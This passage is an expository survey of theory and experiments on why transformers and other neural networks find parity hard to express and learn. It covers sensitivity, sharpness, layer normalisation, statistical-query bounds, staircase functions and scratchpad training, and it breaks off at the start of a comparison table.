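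Hahn proved that transformers with hard attention, where each head reads only the position with the highest score, cannot compute parity. The proof fixes a small share of the input bits at values that make the heads attend to them, after which the output depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with n. Parity depends on all the remaining bits, so the transformer gets some strings wrong once more than c remain. The argument does not apply to AND, because a single 0 determines the output and a head can attend to a 0 wherever it occurs. It does rule out majority, because fixing a tenth of the bits leaves the output undetermined. Ordinary transformers learn majority easily, so the proof does not explain why they have trouble with parity.

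### A transformer that computes parity

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) wrote down weights for a two-layer transformer that computes parity at every length. Let k be the number of ones and n the number of positions, including an extra position 0 at the start, where the network gives its answer.

In the first layer, attention with equal weights gives every position the average k/n. Each position i also carries its own number as i/n, so the feedforward step can compare the two. It computes

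$$\tfrac1n\big[\max(0,k-i-1)-2\max(0,k-i)+\max(0,k-i+1)\big],$$

which is 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else. The network has now marked the position whose number equals the number of ones. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones, and the output is the difference between what they find. It is positive when k is odd and negative when k is even. For even n its value is

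$$s=(-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where c sets how strongly the two heads favour their positions. With c = 1 and n = 100, the network's probability for "odd" is 0.50004 or 0.49996. Chiang and Cholak ran the construction on strings of up to 1,000 bits and it was always right, with the fading confidence that Hahn's lemma requires.

Layer normalisation can restore the confidence. It replaces the vector y at a position by

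$$\mathrm{LN}(y)=\frac{y-\mathrm{mean}(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(y)+\varepsilon}},$$

where σ² is the variance of the vector's entries and ε is a constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a last layer holds the vector (s, −s, 0, …, 0). If ε = 0, the step stretches this vector to a standard length however small s is, and the network can be as confident at a million bits as at ten. Real software always sets ε slightly above zero, typically at 10⁻⁵, and then Hahn's lemma applies again. So the construction doesn't need layer normalisation to be right about parity, only to be sure.

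*A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives another construction, with three layers, whose output is positive for an even number of 1s and negative for an odd number. Hahn and Rofin describe one that uses only majorities. Going from left to right, it checks at each 1 whether more than half of all the 1s have appeared so far. The number of 1s is odd exactly when this is true at more than half of them. With three 1s it is true at the last two, which is more than half, and with four it is again true at the last two, which is only half. Transformers easily learn majority and the comparison of positions, but they fail to learn this combination of the two. Hahn and Rofin observe that each majority contributes an average sensitivity of about √n and that the two multiply to n.

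Chiang and Cholak also tried to train transformers on parity, using the same number of layers and heads and the same position encodings as in their own solution. Training failed with this setup and with many others. To see why, they varied one weight in their solution, the one responsible for computing k/n, whose correct value is 1. The error rose and fell so rapidly around that value that gradient training could hardly have returned the weight to it.

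The swings are unsurprising given the construction. If the weight is 1.02 and the string has 50 ones, the network marks position 51 and gives the opposite answer. With 500 ones, an error of 0.2% does the same. Hahn and Rofin proved that no transformer, whatever its weights, computes parity more robustly on long enough strings.

### The trade-off between weight size and blowup

Hahn's lemma fails at ε = 0 because layer normalisation can then magnify a difference without limit. At each position, layer normalisation multiplies the centred vector by $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$, so with ε = 0 a vector whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.01 grows a hundredfold. To track this magnification for an input x, Hahn and Rofin take the largest factor in each layer, add 1 for technical reasons, and multiply the results over all layers. They call the product Blowup(x).

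Let H be the number of attention heads per layer. For all but a share H/n² of the strings,

$$\frac{s(f,x)}{C\sqrt{n\log n}}\le \mathrm{Blowup}(x)^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Blowup}(x^{\oplus i})^2 .$$

If the network is sensitive at x, then the blowup must be large at x or its neighbours, unless C is large. C grows with the size of the weights, and exponentially with the attention weights in every layer except the first. Keeping the first layer's attention weights out of the exponential is the main technical advance over earlier bounds. The first layer can put all its attention on a single 1 in a string of zeros, but a random string has many ones, so the attention is divided among them. The exceptional strings are rare enough to leave out.

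Averaging over all strings gives

$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Blowup}(x)^2\big]\ \ge\ \frac{s(f)}{\sqrt{n\log n}}-\frac{H}{n}.$$

For parity, s(f) = n, so the right-hand side grows like √n, up to a logarithmic factor. A transformer that computes parity on longer strings therefore needs larger weights, larger blowup, or both. The right-hand side does not grow for FIRST or for the mean of the bits. Majority's average sensitivity, about 0.8√n, is just below the level at which the bound would start to rise. But on strings close to a tie, majority's sensitivity is about n/2, and the bound for single strings requires a blowup of order $n^{1/4}$, either at the string or among its neighbours.

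### Sharpness

A large blowup depends on a near coincidence, since all the entries of a vector must be almost equal just before layer normalisation. Small random changes to the weights are likely to destroy it. Hahn and Rofin measure the damage by the average squared change in the output T when one moves the weights θ by a distance ρ in a random direction:

$$R_{\rho,n}(T)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\big)^2$$

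This is the sharpness of the solution. Their main theorem concerns a transformer with L layers and vectors of d numbers, where d > 12L and the outputs lie between −1 and 1:

$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}R_{\rho,n}(T)\ \ge\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{s(T)}{2n}-L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

The last term shrinks exponentially as the vectors get wider. If the outputs are exactly −1 or +1, the 2 disappears and the bound is the normalised average sensitivity on long strings, which is 1 for parity, one half for a typical random truth table, and 0 for majority and FIRST. A network that gave 0 for every string, and so carried no information about the answer, would also have a mean squared difference of 1 from parity.

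The proof randomly changes the biases, the constants that the network adds just before each layer normalisation, which adds a small random vector to the activations. For the blowup to remain large, the resulting activation vector would have to land in a tiny ball around the point where all entries are equal. In d − 1 dimensions, the probability of that falls with the (d − 1)th power of the ball's radius. This probability remains small even when summed over all n positions and all n neighbours of the string. With high probability, the perturbed network therefore has only a modest blowup, and the inequality for single strings limits its sensitivity to about $n^{1/2+6L/d}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The exponent is below 1 exactly when d > 12L.

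The language model LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, which gives an exponent of 0.55. Parity's sensitivity is n, which is far more than that on long strings. By the Fourier identity, parity's weight is on a large set of bits, while the perturbed network has hardly any weight on large sets, so their outputs must differ substantially.

The theorem lets the strings grow first and only then lets the perturbation shrink, and this order matters. At any fixed length, a small enough change to the weights leaves every answer the same, but the largest harmless change shrinks to zero as the strings get longer. Hahn and Rofin use this to explain why transformers trained on parity at short lengths fail at longer ones. Even if some set of weights works at all lengths, training has to find it exactly, because any error in the weights will cause wrong answers at some length.

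The theorem is informative only for ε = 0. When ε is above zero and the weights are fixed, the output's average sensitivity stays bounded as n grows, by Hahn's lemma, so the right-hand side of the theorem tends to zero or below. This is true of all networks in actual use, so experiments are needed to tell whether the theorem describes them at practical lengths.

The bound also matters for generalisation, because it still holds, on average over random training sets, when sharpness is measured only on the training strings. A flat solution must therefore have limited sensitivity over the whole input space, even if no two training strings are neighbours. If gradient training tends to find flat solutions, as other research suggests, this would explain why transformers fill in missing parts of a truth table in a low-sensitivity way. The theorem doesn't prove that training finds flat solutions.

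### Measurements on trained transformers

Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers on four functions at every input length from 4 to 30 bits, ten times each. They discarded the runs that hadn't learned the function, then measured how much random changes to the weights altered the outputs of the remaining models.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Predicted sharpness, long strings | Measured rise in sharpness per added bit |
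|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | n | at least 1 | 0.050 |
| Majority | about 0.8√n | no lower bound | 0.0018 |
| FIRST | 1 | no lower bound | 0.00006 |
| Mean of the bits | 1/n | no lower bound | −0.00002 (not significant) |

Parity's sharpness rose almost thirty times as fast as majority's and came close to the predicted value of 1 at about 30 bits. These networks used the standard PyTorch implementation, so the pattern appears at short lengths in ordinary networks as well as in the idealised ones that the theorem covers. Hahn and Rofin used much smaller networks to measure the other three functions on longer strings, where majority's sharpness did increase, but they found it infeasible to train networks on parity at those lengths.

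They tested the trade-off between weight size and blowup by varying the learning rate and the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. For every function, networks with smaller weights had larger blowup. With 5-bit inputs, the trade-off for parity was similar to that for the other functions. With 10, 15 and 20 bits, parity needed larger weights than the other functions for the same blowup, as the bound predicts.

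In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the error stayed high and then dropped suddenly to near zero, and sharpness jumped at the same moment. Blowup also increased abruptly, but only slightly. Afterwards weight decay shrank the weights, blowup grew exponentially to compensate, and sharpness partly came back down. Even after 100,000 steps without any weight decay, sharpness remained well above the level that low-sensitivity functions reach quickly. These runs support the theory's description of parity solutions as sharp, but they also show that training can find such solutions at 25 bits.

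Another experiment used random truth tables on ten bits. A transformer was trained on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 rows and then filled in the rest. Filling them in at random would have given the completed tables an average sensitivity of about 5. The transformer's tables had lower sensitivity, and the fewer rows it had been trained on, the lower the sensitivity was. Hahn and Rofin then trained new transformers on all the rows of either the original or the completed tables, and the solutions for the completed tables were less sharp. Both sets of transformers had all 1,024 rows to fit, so the difference in sharpness came from the functions and not from the amount of data. This doesn't prove that the first transformer arrived at its completion because the solution was less sharp, although that is the natural interpretation.

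### Writing out intermediate results

Transformers compute parity well when they can write intermediate results in a scratchpad. For the string 1101, a model would write the running parities 1, 0, 0, 1, the last of which is the answer. Each new entry is the XOR of the previous entry and the next input bit, so its average sensitivity is 2 however long the string is.

Hahn and Rofin prove the general version for finite automata, which are machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a fixed number of states. If the model writes down every state, the sensitivity of each step stays below a constant that does not depend on the string's length, so the sharpness theorem gives no meaningful lower bound on sharpness. In their test, sharpness stayed low and did not clearly increase with length, even for strings of around 300 bits, ten times as long as the longest they used to measure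 parity without a scratchpad. However, the test used an encoder-decoder, a transformer in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output, and their theorem covers only encoders.

Theories of what transformers can express had already shown that they can express more functions with a scratchpad. These theories don't explain why a scratchpad helps with parity, because a transformer can express parity without one. Average sensitivity does distinguish parity with a scratchpad from parity without one, because the scratchpad replaces one function of sensitivity n with n functions of sensitivity 2.

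### Strings on which no flip matters

Kövér and colleagues ask how much of the weight space computes a given function. They fix the position encodings in advance and restrict the weights to a fixed bounded region. They also require the output to be at least ξ when the answer is 1 and at most −ξ when it is 0. This margin excludes solutions like Chiang and Cholak's, whose confidence fades as inputs get longer.

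When ε is above zero, the network computes a constant function on strings of N bits once N exceeds C/(2ξ). A single flip that changes the answer has to move the output by at least 2ξ, but by Hahn's argument it can move the output by at most C/N, so beyond that length no flip can change any answer. Kövér and colleagues also bound the number of functions available at each length. The bound is the same at every length, while the number of truth tables grows as 2^(2^N). Two sets of weights that compute different functions must give outputs at least 2ξ apart on some string. Because the output changes at a limited rate as the weights change, the two sets must lie some minimum distance apart, and a bounded region can hold only a limited number of points with that spacing.

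This covers the networks people use, but it excludes both majority and parity, so it can't explain why one is easier than the other. Each layer can also multiply the blowup by up to 1 + 1/√ε, and C contains the square of the product of these factors. With two layers and ε = 10⁻⁵, that square is about 10¹⁰. Unless the other constants are small, the bound rules nothing out for strings shorter than billions of bits.

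The case ε = 0 is harder and more discriminating. No fixed limit on blowup exists, but for any particular string only a small part of the weight space makes it large, for the same reason as in Hahn and Rofin's proof. For almost all the remaining weights, one flip moves the output by an amount that shrinks to zero as N grows and eventually falls below 2ξ. That string then has sensitivity 0. Kövér and colleagues apply this to many strings at once and add up the chances of failure over all lengths. Because the sum is finite, almost every choice of weights fails at only finitely many lengths. Their theorem is that, with probability 1, a random transformer with L layers and vectors of D numbers has at least

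$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length N.

For almost every setting of the weights, a transformer therefore cannot compute a function with fewer sensitivity-0 strings once the inputs are long enough. Parity, FIRST and all sparse parities have no such strings. Majority has exponentially many, so the theorem does not rule it out, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that a region of positive volume in weight space computes it. They don't claim that having enough sensitivity-0 strings makes a function learnable.

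The theorem reveals a bias because random truth tables are less likely than random transformers to have strings of sensitivity 0. In a random truth table, a string has sensitivity 0 when all N neighbours share its output, which has probability 2⁻ᴺ. The expected number of such strings among all 2ᴺ is therefore exactly 1. For long strings the number follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Random transformers have such strings with probability 1, and they have a great many when D is large compared with L. This comparison doesn't depend on average sensitivity.

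Kövér and colleagues also tested untrained networks on strings of 100 bits, using four ways of drawing the weights and 50 networks for each of ten samples of 10,000 strings. Nearly all strings had a sensitivity at or near 0 under every scheme. This skew is much stronger than the theorem requires, and they suspect that the true number of sensitivity-0 strings grows exponentially. But nearly constant outputs could again be part of the cause, and these networks had a small positive ε, so the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism in the proof.

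After training, the networks that learned their target functions had matching sensitivity profiles. Sensitivities clustered at 1 for FIRST, and at 0 and about 50, half the string length, for majority. Networks trained on parity had higher sensitivity on some strings but never came near the correct profile, in which every string has sensitivity 100.

### What "unlearnable" means in these proofs

Transformers learn FIRST on strings of ordinary length, and those trained by Bhattamishra and colleagues did well on sparse parities, although Kövér and colleagues call both, along with full parity, provably unlearnable. In Kövér and colleagues' runs, parities over 5 to 50 of 100 bits gave patterns resembling those of full parity, so success with sparse parities depends on the set-up.

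"Fragile" here refers to the volume of the set of weights that compute a function. The weights that compute FIRST with a fixed margin at arbitrarily large lengths form a set of measure zero, so a random draw has probability zero of hitting it. If some weights compute FIRST at a single length, such as on 100-bit strings, with a little margin to spare, then slightly different weights do too, and the set for that length has positive volume. The proof shows that this volume shrinks to zero as the length increases.

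The length at which the theorem takes effect isn't known, but one can calculate a lower bound for particular networks. The transformers in Hahn and Rofin's main experiments had D = 128 and L = 2, for which the formula gives $N^{26.75}$ strings of sensitivity 0. At 100 bits this would be about 10⁵³ strings, but only about 10³⁰ exist. The formula exceeds the total number of strings until N reaches 206, so for a network of this size the theorem can't apply to 100-bit strings, and the real threshold could be far higher than 206.

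Transformers do struggle with FIRST when the strings are longer than those in training. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on short strings and tested them on strings of 1,000 bits, and those trained at length 10 did hardly better than guessing. They fail because attention to the first position is diluted as the string grows. If that position's score exceeds all the others by c, its attention weight is $e^c/(e^c+n-1)$. For c = 5 this is 0.60 at 100 positions, 0.13 at 1,000 and 0.015 at 10,000, and eventually the combined influence of the other positions outweighs the first bit. Kövér and colleagues' theorem predicts this kind of failure, in which one set of weights works at some lengths but not at greater ones.

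Chiang and Cholak repaired it by multiplying all attention scores by log n. In their simplest example, the first position then keeps about half the attention at every length. Transformers with this change learned FIRST perfectly from every training length tested. For translation models trained on short sentences and tested on long ones, the change also raised BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by about one point.

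Scaling the scores by log n amounts to letting the weights grow with the length, which violates the fixed weight bound. This small change to the architecture fixes FIRST, which fails on long strings because attention is spread across too many positions. Parity remains fragile because Hahn and Rofin's constant C leaves out the exponential effect of the first layer's attention weights, so scaling them by log n leaves parity solutions as sharp as before. This is a good reason to treat the two functions differently, even though Kövér and colleagues' theorem puts them in the same class. FIRST has average sensitivity 1 and parity has n, so for strings of practical length average sensitivity is a better guide than the number of sensitivity-0 strings.

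Single steps of the parity scratchpad are easy in practice at 300 bits. Read literally, though, the newer theorem would also exclude them, because the XOR of two chosen bits has sensitivity 2 on every string.

Kövér and colleagues connect their result to training through Bayes' rule. If a set of weights has probability zero before any data arrive, it still has probability zero afterwards. This is correct, but the set here contains the weights that work at arbitrarily large lengths, which training on 100-bit strings doesn't require. The argument is therefore much more relevant to whether a trained transformer will keep working on longer strings than to whether it can fit and generalise at its training length.

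The proofs cover only encoders that give one output per string. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same constraints apply to decoders, in which each position attends only to earlier ones. Most large language models are decoders. Neither theorem analyses gradient training step by step. A sharp solution that occupies little volume is plausibly hard to find, and the sudden jump at 25 bits fits that explanation. But training might also fail on parity because the gradient gives almost no information about which way to move, a difficulty that would not depend on attention or layer normalisation.

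## Why gradient training finds parity hard

When the target is a parity, the average error that gradient training minimizes hardly depends on which bits the parity uses, so early gradients contain almost no information about which inputs matter. This difficulty is separate from sensitivity. It arises because a parity is uncorrelated with any smaller set of its own bits, and it affects both feedforward networks and transformers.

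### The signal in the first gradient

If we write bits as −1 and +1, the correlation of $f$ with bit $i$ is the average of $f(x)x_i$ over all inputs, which is the Fourier coefficient of $f$ on that bit alone. For AND and XOR on two bits, this average is over the four rows of the truth table.

| x₁ | x₂ | AND | AND × x₁ | XOR | XOR × x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
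| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Average | | | ½ | | 0 |

The second input gives the same averages. Knowing one input therefore helps predict the output of AND but not of XOR.

Suppose the two relevant bits are among 40 input bits, and the model is a weighted sum $\hat y=\sum_i w_ix_i$. With the correlation loss $-y\hat y$, which falls as the output and the target agree more, the gradient for weight i is minus the correlation of the target with bit i. For AND, the gradient is −½ at the two relevant weights and 0 at the other 38, so one gradient step identifies the relevant bits. For XOR, the gradient is 0 at all 40 weights.

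A weighted sum can't compute XOR anyway, but a hidden layer doesn't remove the problem. In a network of ReLU units, the gradient for a unit's i-th weight is proportional to

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf 1\{w\cdot x+b>0\}\,\big],$$

where the last factor is 1 on strings that activate the unit and 0 on the rest. For a parity, any signal has to come from this factor, and it is usually very faint.

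The majority function on 41 bits has a correlation of 0.125 with each bit. An estimate of that correlation from m random examples has a typical error of about 1/√m, which is 0.03 for a thousand examples, so a thousand examples are enough to detect that the output tends to agree with each bit.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) considers parities of k bits and starts from the fact that any two different parities have correlation 0. The product of two different parities is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two sets, and it is −1 and +1 equally often. If the target is a parity of four bits, the parity of three of them therefore has the same correlation with the target, zero, as a parity of none of them, and a learner finds a nonzero correlation only when it has the whole set.

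### The statistical-query bound

Michael Kearns turned this observation into a lower bound in 1998. In his model, the learner makes statistical queries instead of seeing individual examples. For each query, it chooses a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of q over all examples, with an error of up to τ, the tolerance. One entry of a gradient, averaged over a large batch and suitably scaled, is the answer to such a query, and with m examples in the batch the tolerance is about 1/√m.

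The bound follows from counting. The part of a query's answer that depends on the hidden parity is a Fourier coefficient of a function with values between −1 and 1. By Parseval's theorem, the squares of these coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of them exceed τ. For all other parities, the learner may receive one and the same answer. Each query can therefore rule out at most 1/τ² candidates, and T queries that identify a k-bit parity among n bits must satisfy

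$$\frac{T}{\tau^2}\ \ge\ c\,n^k$$

for fixed k and some constant c. If the tolerance stays fixed, the learner needs about n^k queries.

At a tolerance of 0.1, each query excludes at most 100 of the 91,390 sets of four among 40 bits, so the search takes more than 900 queries. For parities of 20 bits out of 40, the same calculation gives 1.4 billion queries. More precise averages reduce the number of queries but need more examples. At a tolerance of 0.01, a query can exclude up to 10,000 sets, and estimating its average takes about 10,000 examples.

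The bound holds for every architecture trained on noisy averaged gradients. It depends on the number of candidate sets, which can grow while sensitivity stays the same. For example, adding 40 irrelevant bits to a 40-bit input raises the number of four-bit sets about 17-fold, to 1.6 million, but the parity of the same four bits still has average sensitivity 4.

A method that looks at individual examples can escape the bound. Each example of a 40-bit parity gives a linear equation modulo two with 40 unknowns, one for each bit, which are 1 if the bit belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. A few more than 40 examples are usually enough to determine all the unknowns, and Gaussian elimination then solves the equations quickly. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (Kumar, Zou and colleagues, 2026) points out that gradient training with small batches can also escape the bound. In 2020 Emmanuel Abbe and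 Colin Sandon designed networks that carry out algorithms such as Gaussian elimination when trained this way, but these networks are built very differently from standard ones.

So the obstacle is computation, and more data does not necessarily help. In *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) proved that for transformers with bounded weights, the number of examples needed to generalise on a sparse function grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Their guarantee assumes weights that already fit the examples, and finding such weights is the hard part of learning parity.

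### How networks find sparse parities anyway

Searching n^k possibilities is feasible when k is small, and ordinary networks succeed at it. Barak and colleagues trained networks on parities of two, three or four bits, each with 10, 20 or 30 input bits. They used feedforward networks of several widths, single units with wave-shaped activation functions, and transformers, with various loss functions and initialization schemes. In every case, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps for some learning rate. Most set-ups worked even with one example per step, but the transformers needed at least 16. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the scaling of the lower bound.

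During most of a run, the error stayed at the level of guessing, then suddenly fell to zero. Two findings suggest that this drop wasn't a lucky find in a blind search over sets. Blind search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but Barak and colleagues never saw this in a million runs. Runs that shared their starting weights but saw different examples also took similar times, which luck wouldn't explain.

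Barak and his co-authors explain that the first gradient already contains a small signal about which bits belong to the parity. For a ReLU unit with all its weights equal to 1, the derivative is 1 when the sum of the inputs is positive and 0 otherwise, which is a version of the majority function. When bit i is one of the k bits in the parity, the factor $x_i$ in the gradient cancels the same bit in the target, leaving majority's Fourier coefficient on the other k − 1 bits. When bit i isn't in the parity, nothing cancels, and the coefficient is on k + 1 bits. Majority's coefficients shrink as the sets grow, so the relevant weights receive a larger gradient than the irrelevant ones. They call this difference the Fourier gap.

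For a four-bit parity among 41 bits, their formulas give a gradient of size 0.0016 at the four relevant weights and 0.00013 at the other 37. The random error in an average of m examples is about 0.7/√m, so it takes roughly 200,000 examples to reduce the error to 0.0016. With majority as the target, the same unit would have a gradient of 0.063 at every weight, and about 130 examples would be enough. For a $k$-bit parity among $n$ bits, the Fourier gap shrinks as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so the number of examples needed to detect it grows as $n^{k-1}$.

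Barak and his co-authors proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns sparse parities of even size from this signal if the starting weights are −1 or +1 and the batches are very large. Gaussian starting weights and small batches also worked in their experiments, but the proof doesn't cover them because little is known about how small the relevant Fourier coefficients can be for other weights.

A simplified network shows why the error drops so late. It multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own block of the input, and each block contains exactly one relevant bit. Under the correlation loss, the irrelevant weights don't move, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1. With k = 4 and all weights starting at 1, every relevant weight w follows

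$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w^3,\qquad w(t)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-2t}}.$$

In a block of 100 bits, the 99 irrelevant inputs add a random amount to the sum, typically about 10 in size, so the relevant weight must reach about 10 before the output follows the relevant input. The weight reaches 10 at t = 0.495 and becomes infinite at t = 0.5. The error therefore stays near one half for about 99% of the time, although the relevant weights grow throughout.

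Ordinary networks behave similarly. Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose steadily while the error stayed flat, unlike in networks trained on random labels. Networks trained on small fixed sets of examples memorised them first and learned the parity much later, a delay that researchers call grokking.

Later proofs brought the number of examples down to the theoretical minimum for this kind of learning. In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024), Kou, Gu and colleagues analysed a version of gradient training that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. A two-layer network trained this way learns a k-bit parity from about $n^{k-1}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, for k up to the order of √n. The number of hidden units grows exponentially with k but not with n. The lower bound of n^k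 counts queries, and one gradient supplies about n of them, so the number of examples can be smaller by a factor of n. For the XOR of two bits, Margalit Glasgow had proved in 2023 that about n examples suffice.

### Staircases and leaps

Parities are much easier to learn when the target also contains smaller parities that lead up to them. Compare two targets whose three relevant bits are hidden among n:

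$$g(x)=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3,\qquad h(x)=x_1x_2x_3.$$

The target g takes the values ±1 and ±3, so it isn't a Boolean function, but it is the simplest illustration of the principle. Both g and h have degree 3 and depend on the same bits. The first term of g correlates with bit 1, so a network learns that bit right away. The activation of a unit with a large weight on bit 1 then depends on bit 1, which changes the gradient for bit 2. That gradient now contains the average of the product of $x_1x_2$ from the target, $x_2$, and the activation's dependence on $x_1$. This product is a nonzero constant, so the gradient singles out bit 2. Bit 3 follows in the same way. With h as the target, the gradient doesn't single out any bit until the network aligns with all three.

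Abbe and several co-authors introduced such staircase functions in 2021 and characterised the learnable ones more exactly in 2022. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, generalised the idea to a measure they call the leap. List the parities that have nonzero coefficients in the target's Fourier expansion, and put them in the order that introduces new bits most gradually. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any step in this order adds. It is 1 for g and 3 for h. For a function with leap L, they conjecture that a standard network needs about

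$$n^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$$

training steps, each on a fresh example. With 100 bits, that is about 100 steps for g and 10,000 for h, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Methods that only reweight a fixed set of features cannot exploit the difference, and for both targets they need a number of features or examples of order n³.

AND has leap 1 because its expansion contains every subset of its bits, and three-bit majority has leap 1 because its expansion contains every single bit. A parity of k bits has leap k. Learning time therefore depends more on how a function combines its bits than on how many it uses. For example, (x₁ XOR x₂) AND (x₃ XOR x₄) has leap 2 and should take about n steps to learn, while the parity of the same four bits has leap 4 and should take about n³.

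Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units on 100-bit strings. The target was the sum of $x_1$ and the parities of the first five, nine and fourteen bits. The network learned the terms one after another, and the error stayed flat before each drop. The largest leap, from nine bits to fourteen, was 5, so the formula gives about n⁴ steps, or 10⁸. Without the smaller terms, the parity of the fourteen bits would have leap 14 and take about n¹³ steps, or 10²⁶.

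The proof covers two-layer networks trained with a modified procedure on a family of functions whose inputs are normally distributed numbers rather than bits. For Boolean inputs the formula remains a conjecture, with known exceptions for special choices of coefficients. The formula also assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as n grows, so it doesn't apply to majority over the whole input. Majority's strong correlation with each bit is enough to explain why it is easy to learn.

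### Parity of all the bits

The statistical-query bound does not apply to full parity, because there is only one set of all 40 bits and a learner that knows the target is full parity needs no queries. Ordinary networks still have great trouble learning it, so any explanation must refer to a particular kind of network and starting point.

In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) analyze ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The weights start from a Gaussian distribution, and training uses the correlation loss with a little Gaussian noise added at each step. These networks can express parity, but Shoshani and Shamir prove that for any fixed parity of k bits, including full parity, the number of steps needed to make noticeable progress grows exponentially with k once k is large enough.

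The activation factor is again the reason. A unit with random weights is active when a weighted vote of the bits is positive. Shoshani and Shamir proved that the mean square of the correlation between this vote and a k-bit parity is below $6e^{-k/4}$. At 201 bits, the typical correlation with full parity is therefore less than 10⁻¹⁰, compared with about 0.03 for the unweighted vote. When all weights are equal, the vote depends only on the number of ones, and parity alternates with that number. Above the halfway point, groups of strings with successive numbers of ones therefore contribute with opposite signs and cancel, except for a remainder of order 1/√n. Unequal weights blur the boundary between the groups, which nearly eliminates this remainder.

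The theorem's constants are so large that, for a network with 100 hidden units, standard Gaussian weights and noise, and 10,000 steps, it applies to full parity only for inputs of about 1,650 bits or more. Networks fail on far shorter strings, so the theorem offers a plausible mechanism but doesn't show that it explains the failures at 40 or 100 bits.

In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) tested a remedy suggested by the role of equal weights. They started every hidden-layer weight at −1 or +1, chosen by coin toss. Each unit then counts how many bits agree with its pattern of signs, and that count determines the parity of the whole string, up to a sign that is fixed for each unit. They proved that with enough units, of order n⁴ for ReLU, one gradient step on the output weights gives the right answer on every string. Parities that leave out a fixed number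 of bits are also learnable, but they need more units.

They proved that with Gaussian starting weights and otherwise the same training, the network still performs at the level of guessing after any polynomial number of steps. The proof compares training on parity with training on random labels. The two gradients differ by an exponentially small amount, which the noise in training hides, so the weights follow nearly the same path in both cases and the network learns almost nothing about parity.

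Training succeeds only if the starting weights are almost exactly equal in size. It still works after adding Gaussian variation with a standard deviation of order 1/n, but a sufficiently large constant standard deviation prevents learning. Abbe and colleagues also trained networks with three hidden layers on 50-bit parity. Accuracy fell as the variation grew. The networks still learned to some extent at standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, but these settings failed on longer inputs. Training also failed when the starting weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2, or from −1 and +1 with a portion set to zero. Standard initialization methods draw weights from continuous distributions, so in practice the remedy means building the solution into the starting weights.

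Architecture can have a similar effect. An LSTM can solve full parity by repeating one simple update at every position, which greatly shortens the search. This helps only because full parity uses every bit, so the network has no hidden subset to find. Even then, a recurrent architecture is not always enough. Kumar and colleagues trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks without labels to reproduce distributions of bit strings, including distributions in which the number of 1s is always even. The networks learned the local patterns but missed the overall parity. In a small model whose only parameter is the rate r of random bit flips, the gradient shrinks as (1 − 2r)ⁿ for strings of n bits. This factor is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for r = 0.1 and n = 100.

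### Training with intermediate steps

A scratchpad makes parity less fragile and also gives training a usable signal at every step. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analysed this for a one-layer transformer learning the parity of k out of n bits, where k is a power of two. The transformer computes the XOR of pairs of relevant bits, then the XOR of pairs of those results, and so on until one value remains.

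At each node, the transformer has to find the two earlier values to combine. For the right pair, the product of the two values and the correct result is 1 on every example. For wrong pairs, this product normally averages nearly zero. With 64 inputs, there are only 2,016 pairs to tell apart at the first level, compared with about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of 32 bits. Kim and Suzuki proved that slightly more than n² examples and a single gradient update are enough. Their proof relies on teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier results at every step of training instead of its own.

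Without teacher forcing, early mistakes spoil all later steps. Kim and Suzuki added a check that blocks a level of the tree until the level below it produces informative values. The model then learns one level per update and finishes after log₂k updates.

One study compared four training methods on 64-bit strings with 100,000 examples. For 32-bit parities, training on the final answer alone failed completely, even with a model that had several layers. Training on the intermediate results without teacher forcing or a consistency check reduced the error on those results but never improved the final answer. Adding either one led to a correct solution.

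Two features of the setup make the task easier. First, Kim and Suzuki fixed the feedforward part of the transformer so that it turns the average of two values into their XOR, so training only had to direct attention to the right positions. Second, the correct intermediate results reveal much about which bits belong to the parity. A model trained only on final answers would first have to find useful intermediate steps.

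### Why sensitivity doesn't rank functions by difficulty

The following functions of 40 bits show how far sensitivity and the strength of the training signal can diverge.

| Function of 40 bits | Average sensitivity | Correlation with each relevant bit | Possible sets of relevant bits |
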